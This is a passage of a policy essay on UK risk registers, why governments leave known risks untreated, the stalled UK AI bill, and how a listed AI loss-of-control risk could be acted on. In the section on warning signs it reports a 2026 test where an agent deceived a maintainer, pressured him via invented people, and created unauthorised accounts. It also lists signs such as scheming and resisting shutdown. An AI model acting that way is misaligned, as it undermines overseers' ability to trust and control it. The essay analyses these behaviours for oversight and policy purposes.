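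By July 2026 the Cabinet Office had announced that departments were on track to meet all the strategy's medium-term commitments by 2028. These included about £1 billion for health protection under a new pandemic strategy and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. Together, the two sums are less than 1% of the government's Covid-19 spending, which it expects to exceed £376 billion.

A single committee of ministers has overseen resilience since July 2024, and officials have renewed the arrangements for managing each catastrophic risk, according to the UK government's *Module 1 Implementation Update*. The government has also run the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history.

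Pandemics are the clearest British case of a listed risk that later received substantial funding, but the register probably wasn't the reason. They had been listed since the first edition in 2008, and the money came after Covid-19. The evidence of progress also comes from the government itself, which has been wrong about its preparedness before. The previous Biological Security Strategy, published in 2018, described Britain's preparedness planning as "globally renowned" and its response system as "swift, scalable and comprehensive". Less than two years later, officials had to build mass testing and tracing from scratch.

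### Floods and the year 2000 problem

Flood defence is a better example of sustained preparation. In 1953 a storm surge in the North Sea killed 307 people in England and damaged about 24,000 homes. Governments responded with sea walls, warning systems and the Thames Barrier, which began operating in 1982. When another surge struck in December 2013, the water rose higher in some places than in 1953, but it flooded only about 2,800 properties.

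Most of that work began decades before the first register, so listing cannot have caused it. A register may help keep such programmes going, but it doesn't guarantee they deliver what ministers promise. In 2020 the government said its new flood programme would better protect 336,000 properties in England by 2027. The Environment Agency later cut its forecast by 40%, to about 200,000, according to a summary published with *Resilience to severe space weather* by the National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament.

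The year 2000 problem is the best-known case of governments preparing for something that had never happened. Many programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers knew how the failure would occur and exactly when. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide finding and correcting the faults, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

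People still disagree about whether the work to fix the millennium bug prevented a disaster. Sceptics point out that countries which prepared much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on computers, or used software that suppliers elsewhere had already corrected. The bug did cause at least one serious error, when a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But we can't infer from that case how many other serious errors the engineers prevented.

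Governments prepared for the year 2000 problem, which came eight years before Britain's first risk register. They can therefore prepare for an unprecedented danger without a register, at least when it has a known cause, a fixed date and a workable repair. Few dangers have all three, and loss of control of AI has no fixed date.

### Risks that joined the register after they struck

In April 2010 ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed much of Europe's airspace, and airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights. Volcanic eruptions were not in Britain's public risk register at the time, and officials added them in the next full edition, in 2012. Similarly, officials added "digital resilience failure" in July 2026, two years after the CrowdStrike outage.

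The rules make this pattern likely. An internal UK Government guide lists the kinds of evidence that can justify a new entry, starting with lessons from emergencies and exercises. It also allows for new research and changes in the country's vulnerability, so a department doesn't have to wait for a disaster. One example is the 2026 entry for cyberattacks on water infrastructure, which officials linked to advances in AI.

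Adding a risk to the register after it has happened is still worthwhile, because volcanoes erupt again and companies will release more faulty updates. But the entry comes too late to help with the first event, and for a danger that might happen only once, there would be no later edition to add it to.

Health officials use the name "Disease X" for an unknown pathogen that could cause a serious international outbreak, and Covid-19 was a Disease X when it appeared. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) now assesses influenza and coronavirus pandemics separately, which corrects the omission of 2019. But it leaves out Disease X because the agency did not consider the method "appropriate for an entirely hypothetical threat". The agency expects a new disease to resemble one of the scenarios it has already described.

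Before 2020, officials made a similar assumption, which they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The agency now has a much better basis for it, with 22 risks, including five ways a disease can spread. The assumption could still be wrong, and the agency admits that it cannot guarantee the resemblance.

### What the auditors found

In three audits, the National Audit Office compared the government's assessments with what it was able to do. The first (National Audit Office, 2021) examined preparations for Covid-19 and found that the government had no detailed plans for supporting people who needed to shield at home, for schemes to protect jobs or for mass disruption to schools. This fits Hallett's account, because planners who expected healthy people to carry on as normal had little reason to write such plans.

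In 2023 the National Audit Office examined how the government prepares for droughts, heatwaves, storms and surface water flooding, and judged the government "underprepared for extreme weather events". The government had not settled how resilient it wanted the country to be, which made it hard to decide how much to spend or to tell when it had done enough. These events happen often, so officials have far better evidence about them than about pandemics. This suggests that poor evidence is not the only reason for weak preparation.

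The most recent audit, *Risk management in government*, was published on 18 November 2026 and covers risks from pandemics and cyberattacks to fraud and late projects. The National Audit Office found that many public bodies had strengthened their risk management, but that most of the progress had been in "tools, frameworks and processes". Bodies varied widely in how far they used risk management to make decisions, respond to new threats and handle risks that cross departmental boundaries, though the auditors also found good practice. Because the audit examined much more than the national risk register, it is only indirect evidence of how government handles the risks listed there.

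The inquiry's evidence includes two cases in which public bodies listed a risk in their registers but did not prepare enough for it. In 2018–19 Northern Ireland's health department wrote in its own risk register that the health and care sector might be unable to respond to an emergency because of "inadequate planning and preparedness". It did too little to fix this, and the inquiry heard that it lacked the resources. The scores in the Welsh government's register suggested that it had become better at limiting the harm from a pandemic. Its most senior official, Andrew Goodall, later admitted that the entries had probably given "some inappropriate assurance".

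Crisis plans can also become outdated while the risk is still listed. The Cabinet Office is updating the classified war plans known as the "War Books", which officials last revised in 2004.

### What can be inferred about listing

No study appears to have compared listed risks with similar unlisted ones. The closest thing to a comparison is in the pandemic case, where officials wrote scenarios for two dangers but not for a third.

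| Danger | Worst case in the 2019 assessment | What existed by January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic | 820,000 deaths | National strategy, draft emergency law, a major exercise with most lessons unfinished |
| Small outbreak of another new disease | 200 deaths | Four specialist centres with two beds each, small-scale contact tracing |
| Pandemic of another new disease | No scenario | No plan on that scale |

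The preparations broadly matched the scenarios. Public Health England, the agency responsible for testing and tracing, had only ever planned for a few hundred cases. That was too few even for the small outbreak, in which officials expected 2,000 casualties as well as the 200 deaths, but the plan was for an outbreak of that kind. This suggests that a register entry influences what officials prepare for, even when they don't finish preparing. It also suggests that a badly chosen scenario can do harm by convincing people that they have dealt with a whole class of danger.

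But the match does not prove that the entries caused the preparations. Ebola and MERS had frightened officials into funding the specialist centres, and the experts who shaped the scenarios also advised on the plans. Officials might have written a national influenza strategy without any register, because influenza had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009.

The record is also biased towards failure, because public inquiries follow disasters and auditors look for weaknesses. If a register entry persuaded a water company to buy generators and the taps kept running through a power cut, there would be no inquiry and probably no headline. It is just as easy to overstate success, because an official can claim credit for every disaster that did not happen. People have argued, for example, about whether the very expensive programme to fix the year 2000 problem prevented anything.

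Officials may already hold the records for a better test, because they keep risks that don't qualify for the register "under review". Researchers with access to that list could compare the risks that narrowly missed the register with those that narrowly qualified, and check five years later which had a tested plan, a budget and a named official in charge. If the two groups were about equally prepared, campaigners who want an entry for loss of control of AI would do better to ask for the plan and the budget directly.

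## Why do governments leave known risks untreated?

Governments often know about a risk for years, and sometimes have a plan for it, without doing much to reduce it. Researchers call this delay between receiving a warning and acting on it the *warning-response gap*. Their explanations are based mostly on floods, pensions and wars, so they may not apply to AI. One way to find out is to see whether they explain why the British government, which promised a law in July 2024 covering the most powerful AI models, had not introduced one by December 2026.

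### Do voters reward prevention?

One explanation is that voters reward politicians for help after a disaster but not for preventing one. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this using the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county's vote for the president's party with federal spending on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and separately with spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning.

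Counties that receive a lot of relief differ from others in many ways, so comparing them directly would mislead. Healy and Malhotra therefore looked at how each county's vote changed as spending there changed. They allowed for national swings, the damage disasters had done in the county, and the party's result in the previous election.

If disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. An estimated $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Presidents seem to have understood these incentives, because between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

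Healy and Malhotra also estimated what a dollar of preparedness was worth. They found that spending 1% more on it, about $6.7 million, reduced disaster damage over the next four-year election cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving per dollar was

$$\frac{0.00105 \times \$47{,}000\text{ million}}{\$6.7\text{ million}} \approx \$7.37.$$

A flood wall lasts longer than four years, so they added the savings from later cycles. They discounted these by 4% a year for interest and 6% a year for wear, which together shrink the benefit by a factor of about 1.48 per cycle:

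$$\frac{7.37}{1.48} + \frac{7.37}{1.48^2} + \dots = \frac{7.37}{1.48 - 1} \approx \$15.$$

People often quote this $15 without its uncertainty. The margin of error on the 0.105% alone gives a range of about $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average for projects the government chose to fund. If officials funded the most urgent ones first, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge they may have, the next project would return less than the average.

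Their other results show that voters rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it funded shared benefits such as clearing debris. Voters may simply have liked receiving a cheque. They also ignored preparedness projects that the government started and finished within one presidential term, so short-sightedness about delayed benefits can't be the whole explanation.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argued in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters want prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said the government should put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% said the opposite. The researchers then asked people to imagine a state governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on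 relief.

People give up nothing by approving of an imaginary governor, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Of the referendums that state legislatures put to voters at general elections, they found 11 that dealt only with disaster preparedness. Voters approved nine of these (82%), compared with 75% of the whole group. But the sample is small, and some of the votes took place soon after a disaster, when support was probably highest.

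The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gilens and colleagues told every respondent what the governor had spent, but few real voters know what their government spends on drainage. Voters could want prevention and still not reward it because they never hear about it. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. A 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, summarized in 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, found that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparation before it. If they are wrong, a minister who prepares for a risk has more to gain from publicizing the work than most ministers assume.

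### When the costs come first

Prevention also means that people pay now for something they may not need for decades. Pensions are similar, since a government that raises contributions today annoys workers who will not retire for 30 years. Some governments have raised them anyway, and Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the Long Term*, used the history of pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to work out when governments make this choice.

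In a lecture, the political scientist Jonathan Boston explains Jacobs's three conditions for long-term investment (Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*). Such investment is most likely when all three hold: politicians feel fairly safe from losing office, the political elite agrees that the policy will work, and the organized groups that would pay for it find the bargain acceptable.

This account is more useful than saying that politicians are short-sighted, because it can explain why the same country invests at one time and not at another. But each condition is a matter of degree, so after a failure we can nearly always find one that was not quite met. Pensions are also unusually predictable. Actuaries know roughly how many of today's 35-year-olds will reach 65, and nobody has comparable figures for AI.

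### When nobody owns the risk

The business-school professors Bazerman and Watkins wrote the 2004 book *Predictable Surprises*. They define a predictable surprise, according to MDWiki's *Predictable surprise*, as a worsening problem that some people know about and that will probably end in a crisis, but that leaders do not treat as a priority or respond to quickly enough.

Bazerman blames a mixture of cognitive, organizational and political causes. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), he said that busy people who come across something puzzling often don't look into it, partly because they don't expect bad news to make them happier. Organizations make this worse by dividing information among several people, so that nobody knows the whole problem.

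Bazerman's main example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to his later article *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise*, the US government learned in 1995 of a failed plot to hijack 11 airliners at once and to crash a light plane full of explosives into CIA headquarters. Official reviews had also described lax screening at American airports. Officials at the time had to pick these facts out from thousands of other reports without knowing which ones would matter, so the warning was less clear to them than it looks now.

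Government departments have another reason to neglect shared risks. If the science department pays to monitor AI agents and this prevents an attack on hospitals, the health department keeps the savings. Neither department has much reason to put this monitoring at the top of its budget request.

A risk can go untreated even when a department is responsible for it. Britain's health department was responsible for the risk of pandemic influenza, yet it did not finish acting on most of the lessons from its main exercise.

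### Warnings that compete with other warnings

All of these explanations assume that somebody gave a clear warning. *Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) questioned this assumption after studying the conflicts in Rwanda (1994), Darfur (2003), Georgia (2008) and Ukraine (2014). It found that researchers had blamed leaders' lack of political will too readily and had underestimated how hard it is to warn persuasively. A report of troops near a border becomes a warning only when somebody tells a decision-maker what is likely to happen.

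*Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) describes how decision-makers see warnings. Experts rarely encounter warnings in their own work, but senior officials hear them constantly, usually with a request for money. Officials learn to ask what the person warning them stands to gain. They also hear experts contradict each other and remember alarms that came to little. In 2020, for example, many still remembered that critics had accused Britain of overreacting to swine flu in 2009.

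Recent experience can also make governments more likely to heed a warning. They acted early against ethnic conflict in Macedonia in 2001, partly because the war in Kosovo was fresh in leaders' minds. Other warnings succeeded because they addressed leaders' own concerns. One of the most effective warnings Meyer's team found covered both how many people would suffer in a conflict and how it would affect evangelical Christian voters at home.

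False alarms can make later warnings less credible. *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, a mathematical study inspired by the World Health Organization's alerts, models an agency that receives early information about repeated dangers. Each time, the agency must weigh getting a response now against protecting its reputation for accuracy. The model fits storms and outbreaks, where people can soon check whether the agency was right. Nobody can build a record of correct warnings about permanent loss of control over AI, because it can happen only once.

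This account can excuse leaders too easily, since they can always say afterwards that a warning was vague. Meyer recommends treating such excuses with "a healthy dose of scepticism". All four conflicts in the book broke out, so they cannot show how often equally confident warnings were wrong.

### When somebody has a reason to object

Preventive rules often impose large costs on a few companies and spread small benefits across everyone else. The companies therefore have a strong reason to fight the rules, while most people who would benefit have never heard of them. Bazerman and Watkins consider such special interests the main political cause of predictable surprises.

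Their two main examples are aviation security and company auditing. Before September 2001, airlines opposed the cost of tighter security. Arthur Levitt, the head of the American financial regulator, proposed major reforms to auditing before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, but could not get them through. At the time, the large accounting firms' consulting revenue was growing twice as fast as their audit revenue, according to Westfair Online.

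Both examples come from industries that later suffered a disaster. Companies also object to many rules that would have prevented nothing, and a self-interested objection can still be correct. Showing that lobbying caused a failure would require evidence that the government would have acted without it.

### When doing nothing is the right decision

A government that tried to treat every risk it knew about would run out of money. Boston suggests that failing to act is morally unjustified when a harm is clearly foreseeable, serious and avoidable, and preventing it is easily affordable. He accepts that people can reasonably disagree about how likely or serious the harm is, whether anyone can avoid it, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

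Whether a programme to reduce a risk is worth funding can depend on how likely the risk is judged to be. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster has a 2% chance of happening and would cost £5 billion, so the expected loss is £100 million. A programme that removes a quarter of that loss is worth £25 million. If it costs £40 million, ministers should turn it down. But if the true chance is 5%, the same programme is worth £62.5 million and they should accept it. For a hypothetical risk, nobody may be able to tell whether the chance is 2% or 5%.

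The calculation also depends on whether any known measure would reduce the risk. If none would, spending money on one is a waste, however terrible the disaster would be. This is a good argument against passing a useless law, but not against funding research, which might find a measure that works.

The argument's weakness is that any minister who has simply not got round to treating a risk can use it. A minister who has decided to accept a risk should be able to say who made the decision, why, and what would change it.

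### The AI bill that did not arrive

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. After winning the election, it repeated the commitment in July in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans. The expected bill would have required companies to give their models to what is now the AI Security Institute for testing.

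By early 2025 the government had delayed its AI bill until the summer at the earliest. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reports that ministers feared a backlash from the new Trump administration. A senior Labour source told *The Guardian* that there were "no hard proposals". Another source suggested that a bill had been ready before Christmas, but that ministers worried it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Both accounts could be true if officials had drafted something that ministers had not agreed on.

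Ministers acknowledged the danger. At the Munich Security Conference that February, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". At London Tech Week in June, the government repeated its promise to legislate. Yet a year after the election it had apparently not even published a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*.

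About two months before the next King's Speech, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly described the government's approach as "wait and see". It pointed out that the government itself had admitted that several problems with AI needed new legislation.

The King's Speech on 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills. None would regulate AI further, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). The Regulating for Growth Bill would let businesses test new products, including AI, under temporarily relaxed rules. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) concludes that the government had chosen to deal with AI through changes in particular sectors instead of a single law. Since ministers found time for a bill that loosens rules on AI, a shortage of parliamentary time is not a convincing explanation for the lack of further regulation.

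In September a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill, but Narayan, the AI minister, saw no need for the ban on superintelligence that campaigners wanted. In December the magazine *Business Quarter* reported that Burnham, the new prime minister, had indicated that international principles should come first.

Over two years, the explanation changed from American anger and lost investment to there being no need for a bill, and then to the need for other countries to agree. The people giving the reasons had also changed, so this doesn't prove bad faith. But the outcome stayed the same throughout, so there may be another reason for it.

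### Lobbying, rivals and missing information

Lobbying may be one reason, and the best figures on it come from the United States. García Martínez, the ControlAI campaigner, writes that technology companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into two super PACs before the 2026 midterm elections, to unseat politicians who did not support AI development strongly enough. (A super PAC is a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates.) She also cites a count of the federal lobbyists that four companies employed in 2024: 126 at Amazon, 90 at Alphabet, 65 at Meta and 18 at OpenAI.

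García Martínez wants more people to lobby on the other side, so she has a reason to choose striking figures. Most of these lobbyists probably spent much of their time on subjects such as tax and competition law. The figures also measure what companies spent, not what they got for it. A super PAC can still influence politicians it never targets, because a member of Congress who sees a colleague lose may avoid the subject.

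There is much less evidence about lobbying in Britain. Some MPs told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them, but this does not connect any company to the bill's delay.

Fear of losing a race is a better-supported explanation, although the fear takes a different form in Britain than in America. Vance worried about China, whereas British ministers, if the 2025 sources were right, worried about losing investment and angering Washington. If Narayan is right that Britain cannot build superintelligence, it has no lead to lose, which makes the American version hard to apply, but it could still lose offices, jobs and goodwill.

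Governments also depend on AI companies for information. The AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it needs developers to cooperate. Even its investigation of the July 2026 test lacked details of Anthropic's training. Ministers who need this cooperation might hesitate to annoy the companies, but no minister appears to have given this as a reason. Dependence on the companies is also an argument for the bill, which would have made testing compulsory.

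### Does public concern change votes?

Most Americans are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Public concern about AI has not been enough to produce strict federal laws in the United States. The federal government still relies on voluntary commitments, and Congress has not passed the Sanders-Casar bill. This may change, since the polls are recent and Congress is slow. But someone can be very concerned about AI and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices, and people can easily tell a pollster they are "somewhat concerned" without caring much about the issue.

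Axios notes that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres before the argument about extinction reached them. Voters can see a higher electricity bill and blame someone for it, much as the voters in Healy and Malhotra's study could see a relief payment, but they can't see a catastrophe that a law has prevented.

Gilens and colleagues' method could settle part of this. Researchers could describe candidates who had supported or opposed a law on advanced AI, randomly vary their party and position on prices, and measure how many votes their stance on the AI law won or lost them. The polls so far show that a politician could support regulation without offending most voters, but not that the politician would gain anything by it.

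### Which explanations fit the AI record?

Britain's delay in legislating does not fit well with the explanations that warnings fail to reach governments or fail to persuade them, because its technology secretary had publicly warned of catastrophe. Ministers may have believed the warning less firmly than they stated it, but they had accepted it in public before the delay. Meyer's advice that a warning should include something to do today fits better, since seven months after the King's Speech one source said there were still no hard proposals.

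The science department was responsible for the bill, so having no one in charge does not explain the delay either. It may explain the slow progress on emergency planning, for which Narayan did not name a lead official.

Electoral safety should have helped too, since Labour had a very large majority in 2024 and up to five years before the next election. The case is still consistent with Jacobs's theory because his other two conditions were missing. Experts and politicians disagreed about what a law would achieve, and ministers feared that the companies affected might take their investment elsewhere.

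The theory that voters do not reward prevention predicts that governments will spend too little on preparing, yet Burnham's Budget put more money into cyber defences and AI testing. That may still be too little, and it came at a time of highly visible cyberattacks. But the government has been more willing to spend taxpayers' money on AI risks than to impose duties on AI companies, even though a testing requirement would cost the Treasury very little. The reason for that preference is resistance from the companies, or ministers' fear of it, rather than voters' indifference.

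Ministers' fear of losing investment and provoking Washington therefore fits the record best, because it explains why they could spend money, fund research and propose international principles without bringing the bill forward. The direct evidence is still thin, because it comes mainly from anonymous sources who spoke to a newspaper in early 2025. Lobbying may have encouraged the fear, but ministers could have developed it on their own.

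The government could also have been right to wait. Most of the leading developers are American, nobody knows how to prove that a very advanced system is safe, and a British law might have driven companies away without making anyone safer. These are reasonable grounds for rejecting a particular bill, but much weaker grounds for going a year without a consultation. A consultation would have cost little and bound nobody, and ministers could have used it to ask whether a workable law existed.

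## What would make a listed AI risk lead to action?

Scoring a risk doesn't oblige anyone to act. An entry is more likely to lead to action if someone is responsible for the risk, knows which warning sign should prompt a response, and has already agreed what to do. That person also needs legal powers, money and practice, and an outsider has to check that the arrangements work. If one of these is missing, the others can be useless. After Exercise Alice, officials had a list of 12 actions, but the health department never assigned them to anyone.

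The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database lists more than 2,200 measures from 47 published frameworks, sorted by who should carry them out and when. An official drafting an entry on loss of control could easily find possible actions there, but would have more trouble choosing five and persuading a named person to take responsibility for each.

### Who would own the risk?

The most detailed British plan for assigning ownership of risks came from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, borrowed a structure that banks use. The first line would be eight units inside government departments, each with two to six civil servants. One unit would cover AI. The second line would be a Chief Risk Officer, who could assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account.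 The third would be a 13-person institute outside government, which would audit the first two.

The plan would cost £8.26 million a year. Of this, £4.12 million would pay for the three lines and £4.14 million would let the Chief Risk Officer start making changes. That is less than a third of the £27 million available from the Alignment Project, a funding consortium through which the AI Security Institute supports research on making AI systems behave as intended.

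Ord justified the spending partly with his estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years, including one in ten from AI. Many people reject these judgements. But the units would also deal with pandemics and the electricity grid, so a minister could reject Ord's figures and still want the structure.

The banks' experience is a better reason for doubt. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated British banks after a series of scandals, concluded that the three lines had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities were blurred, and risk staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. Ord anticipated part of this problem by insisting that the Chief Risk Officer be very senior and have some independence from politics. The government's 2022 resilience framework created a weaker role, a head of resilience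 who would set guidance and encourage good practice.

Hallett recommended that the government stop relying on lead departments to prepare for emergencies that affect the whole country, and put the Cabinet Office in charge instead. *The Little Amber Book*, the UK government's guide to how central government handles crises, describes a compromise in which one department still owns the risk, but the Cabinet Office shares responsibility for planning and leads the response. That would suit a loss of control over AI, because the science department understands the models but does not run hospitals or power stations. However, the department and the Cabinet Office might each wait for the other to act.

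### What should trigger a response?

A risk owner also needs to know when to act. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. Analysts decide in advance which signs would suggest that an attack is coming, then look for them.

The report proposes seven signs for AI: scheming against operators, manipulating people, deceiving them, resisting shutdown, obtaining resources without permission, pursuing a goal the developers did not intend, and behaving gradually worse after release. It then defines a scale of warning levels.

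| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls and corrections fail, with harm on a large scale |

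The July 2026 test at the AI Security Institute shows that this scale is hard to apply. It was a controlled test, which points to level 1. But the agent deceived a maintainer, pressured him through invented people, and created unauthorised accounts. Those are arguably three signs in one case, which points to level 4. Two competent officials could therefore disagree by three levels about the best-documented incident available. The summary of the levels also doesn't specify a response for each one, although the report says organisations should agree on responses before they need them.

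A definition can also be too broad to trigger action. In September 2025, two US senators introduced a bill that, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' summary, counts an AI system that "behaves contrary to human instruction" as a loss-of-control scenario. That wording would cover a chatbot that ignores a word limit.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggests a more precise trigger. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the model is safe enough. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. For example, if the document claimed that the model could not reach the internet from its test environment, a single successful connection would count as an incident. The drawback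 is that developers would write the claims. A company that promised only "appropriate safeguards" would have almost nothing to report, so someone outside the company would have to reject vague claims.

Governments also need to hear about incidents that companies miss or don't disclose. In February 2026, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a report on how the British government can govern loss of control of AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI*. The day before, it released a prototype "observatory" for detecting such incidents in the real world.

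### Who could order a company to act?

A risk's owner may receive a warning and know what to do, but lack the power to do it. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI emergency. Gevao summarises its main proposals in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. Ministers would be able to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models during a crisis, and companies would have to report serious incidents.

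The report's author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, told TIME that ministers relying on laws written 20 or 50 years ago might pull levers and find "they're not really attached to anything". The report makes 34 proposals, including regular exercises. Shaffer Shane said Britain could prepare for emergencies without regulating the models themselves, a step that might annoy the US government. He admitted that this meant accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed" than anyone would ideally want.

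People who fear extinction will find that concession too large, since no emergency order can reverse a permanent loss of control. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) goes further than Shaffer Shane by calling for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also calls for better preparation for failures. Microsoft can afford compliance costs that might put a smaller rival out of business, but its own models would have to be tested too.

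Sceptics of the emergency powers argue that if hospitals depend on a model, an order to switch it off could do more harm than the incident. They add that most of the leading developers are American, so a British order might affect only their British customers.

In October 2026 the government nevertheless proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This weakens the argument that fear of Washington has kept ministers from imposing duties on AI companies, though a clause in a cyber bill attracts less attention than an AI bill would. Being able to inspect a company also does not mean being able to stop its model within hours.

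### Does a duty to report work?

Ministers can choose whether to use a power, but they have to meet a duty. Britain has tried imposing a duty on itself for climate change, another long-term danger, which the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee used as a case study in its 2021 report on extreme risks.

The Climate Change Act 2008 sets a legally binding target for greenhouse gas emissions in 2050, which Parliament tightened to net zero in 2019. Ministers must set emissions limits, called carbon budgets, for each five-year period about 12 years ahead. An independent Climate Change Committee advises on the limits and reports to Parliament every year on progress, and the government must reply by 15 October.

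Britain met its first three carbon budgets. In the third, which covered 2018 to 2022, emissions were about 15% below the limit. By 2024 annual emissions were roughly half their 1990 level, and most of the fall had come since 2008. The duty also had some legal force. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government had not adequately explained how its policies would meet the budgets, and in 2024 it found the replacement plan unlawful too.

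It is hard to say how much of the fall in emissions the Act caused, because nobody can observe Britain without it. Power companies also had financial reasons to replace coal, and the pandemic helped Britain meet its third carbon budget. In a 2020 study of 133 countries, Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser found that each new climate law reduced emissions per unit of economic output by 0.78% a year in its first three years and by 1.79% a year after that. This suggests that such laws help, but that one law does not explain why emissions fell by half.

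The Act also covers adaptation to climate change, where it has worked much less well. Ministers must assess the risks that climate change poses to the country and publish a programme for adapting to them, and the same committee reports every two years. This part of the Act has no equivalent of a carbon budget. In April 2025 the committee assessed the government's delivery of adaptation and did not rate any outcome as "good".

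Both halves of the Act have regular reports and the same independent scrutineer, but only the emissions half has a numerical limit. The comparison is imperfect because cutting emissions and preparing for floods are different jobs, and emissions are much easier to count. Still, it suggests that an annual report on AI risks would not be enough, and that the duty should also include something measurable. Loss of control has no unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide, but an inspector could time how long it takes, in an exercise, to confirm that every copy of an agent has stopped. Ministers could then set a limit on that time and lower it each year.

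A law can also lose its political support. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act.

### Acting without a probability

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think even a 5% chance of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a security priority. That argument won't persuade an official who thinks the chance is 0.01%, and nobody can show which of them is right.

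The *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, supported by the Montreal AI research institute Mila, tries to avoid this argument. It recommends three kinds of policy that do not depend on knowing the probability, according to the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 article by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé. Governments can reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads, and keep the ability to change course as they learn more. For example, a hospital could keep an offline copy of its records, separate its pharmacy system from its email, and sign a contract that lets it change AI supplier within a month. The offline copy and the separate systems would also help against criminals and careless software updates.

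These measures matter more as people rely more on AI. The article reports that the share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* says the *International AI Safety Report* also calls for this sort of resilience, including stronger infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats. In September 2026, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, similarly responded to warnings of extinction by urging countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

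A minister still has to decide how much to spend. One method is to work out how likely the disaster would have to be for a measure to pay for itself. Suppose a bounded loss of control would cost £20 billion, and that Ord's £8.26 million plan would remove 5% of the risk each year. Both the £20 billion and the 5% are invented. The break-even chance, with costs in millions of pounds, is

$$\frac{8.26}{20{,}000 \times 0.05} \approx 0.0083,$$

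or about 0.8% a year. The minister no longer has to choose between 0.01% and 5%, only to decide whether the chance is above or below 0.8%. But if the plan removes just 1% of the risk, the break-even chance rises to about 4%. People who disagree about the danger may find that they really disagree about whether the plan would work, and an exercise can provide some evidence on that.

Insurers could also replace the £20 billion guess with an estimate. The American government already requires them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks.

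Resilience is little use against a disaster from which nobody recovers, and hospitals and taxpayers pay for it, rather than the companies whose systems create the danger. A government that has spent heavily on backups may also feel that it has done its part. These measures are worth having almost regardless of how likely a disaster is, but governments still have to decide whether to regulate developers too.

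### Do incidents lead to laws?

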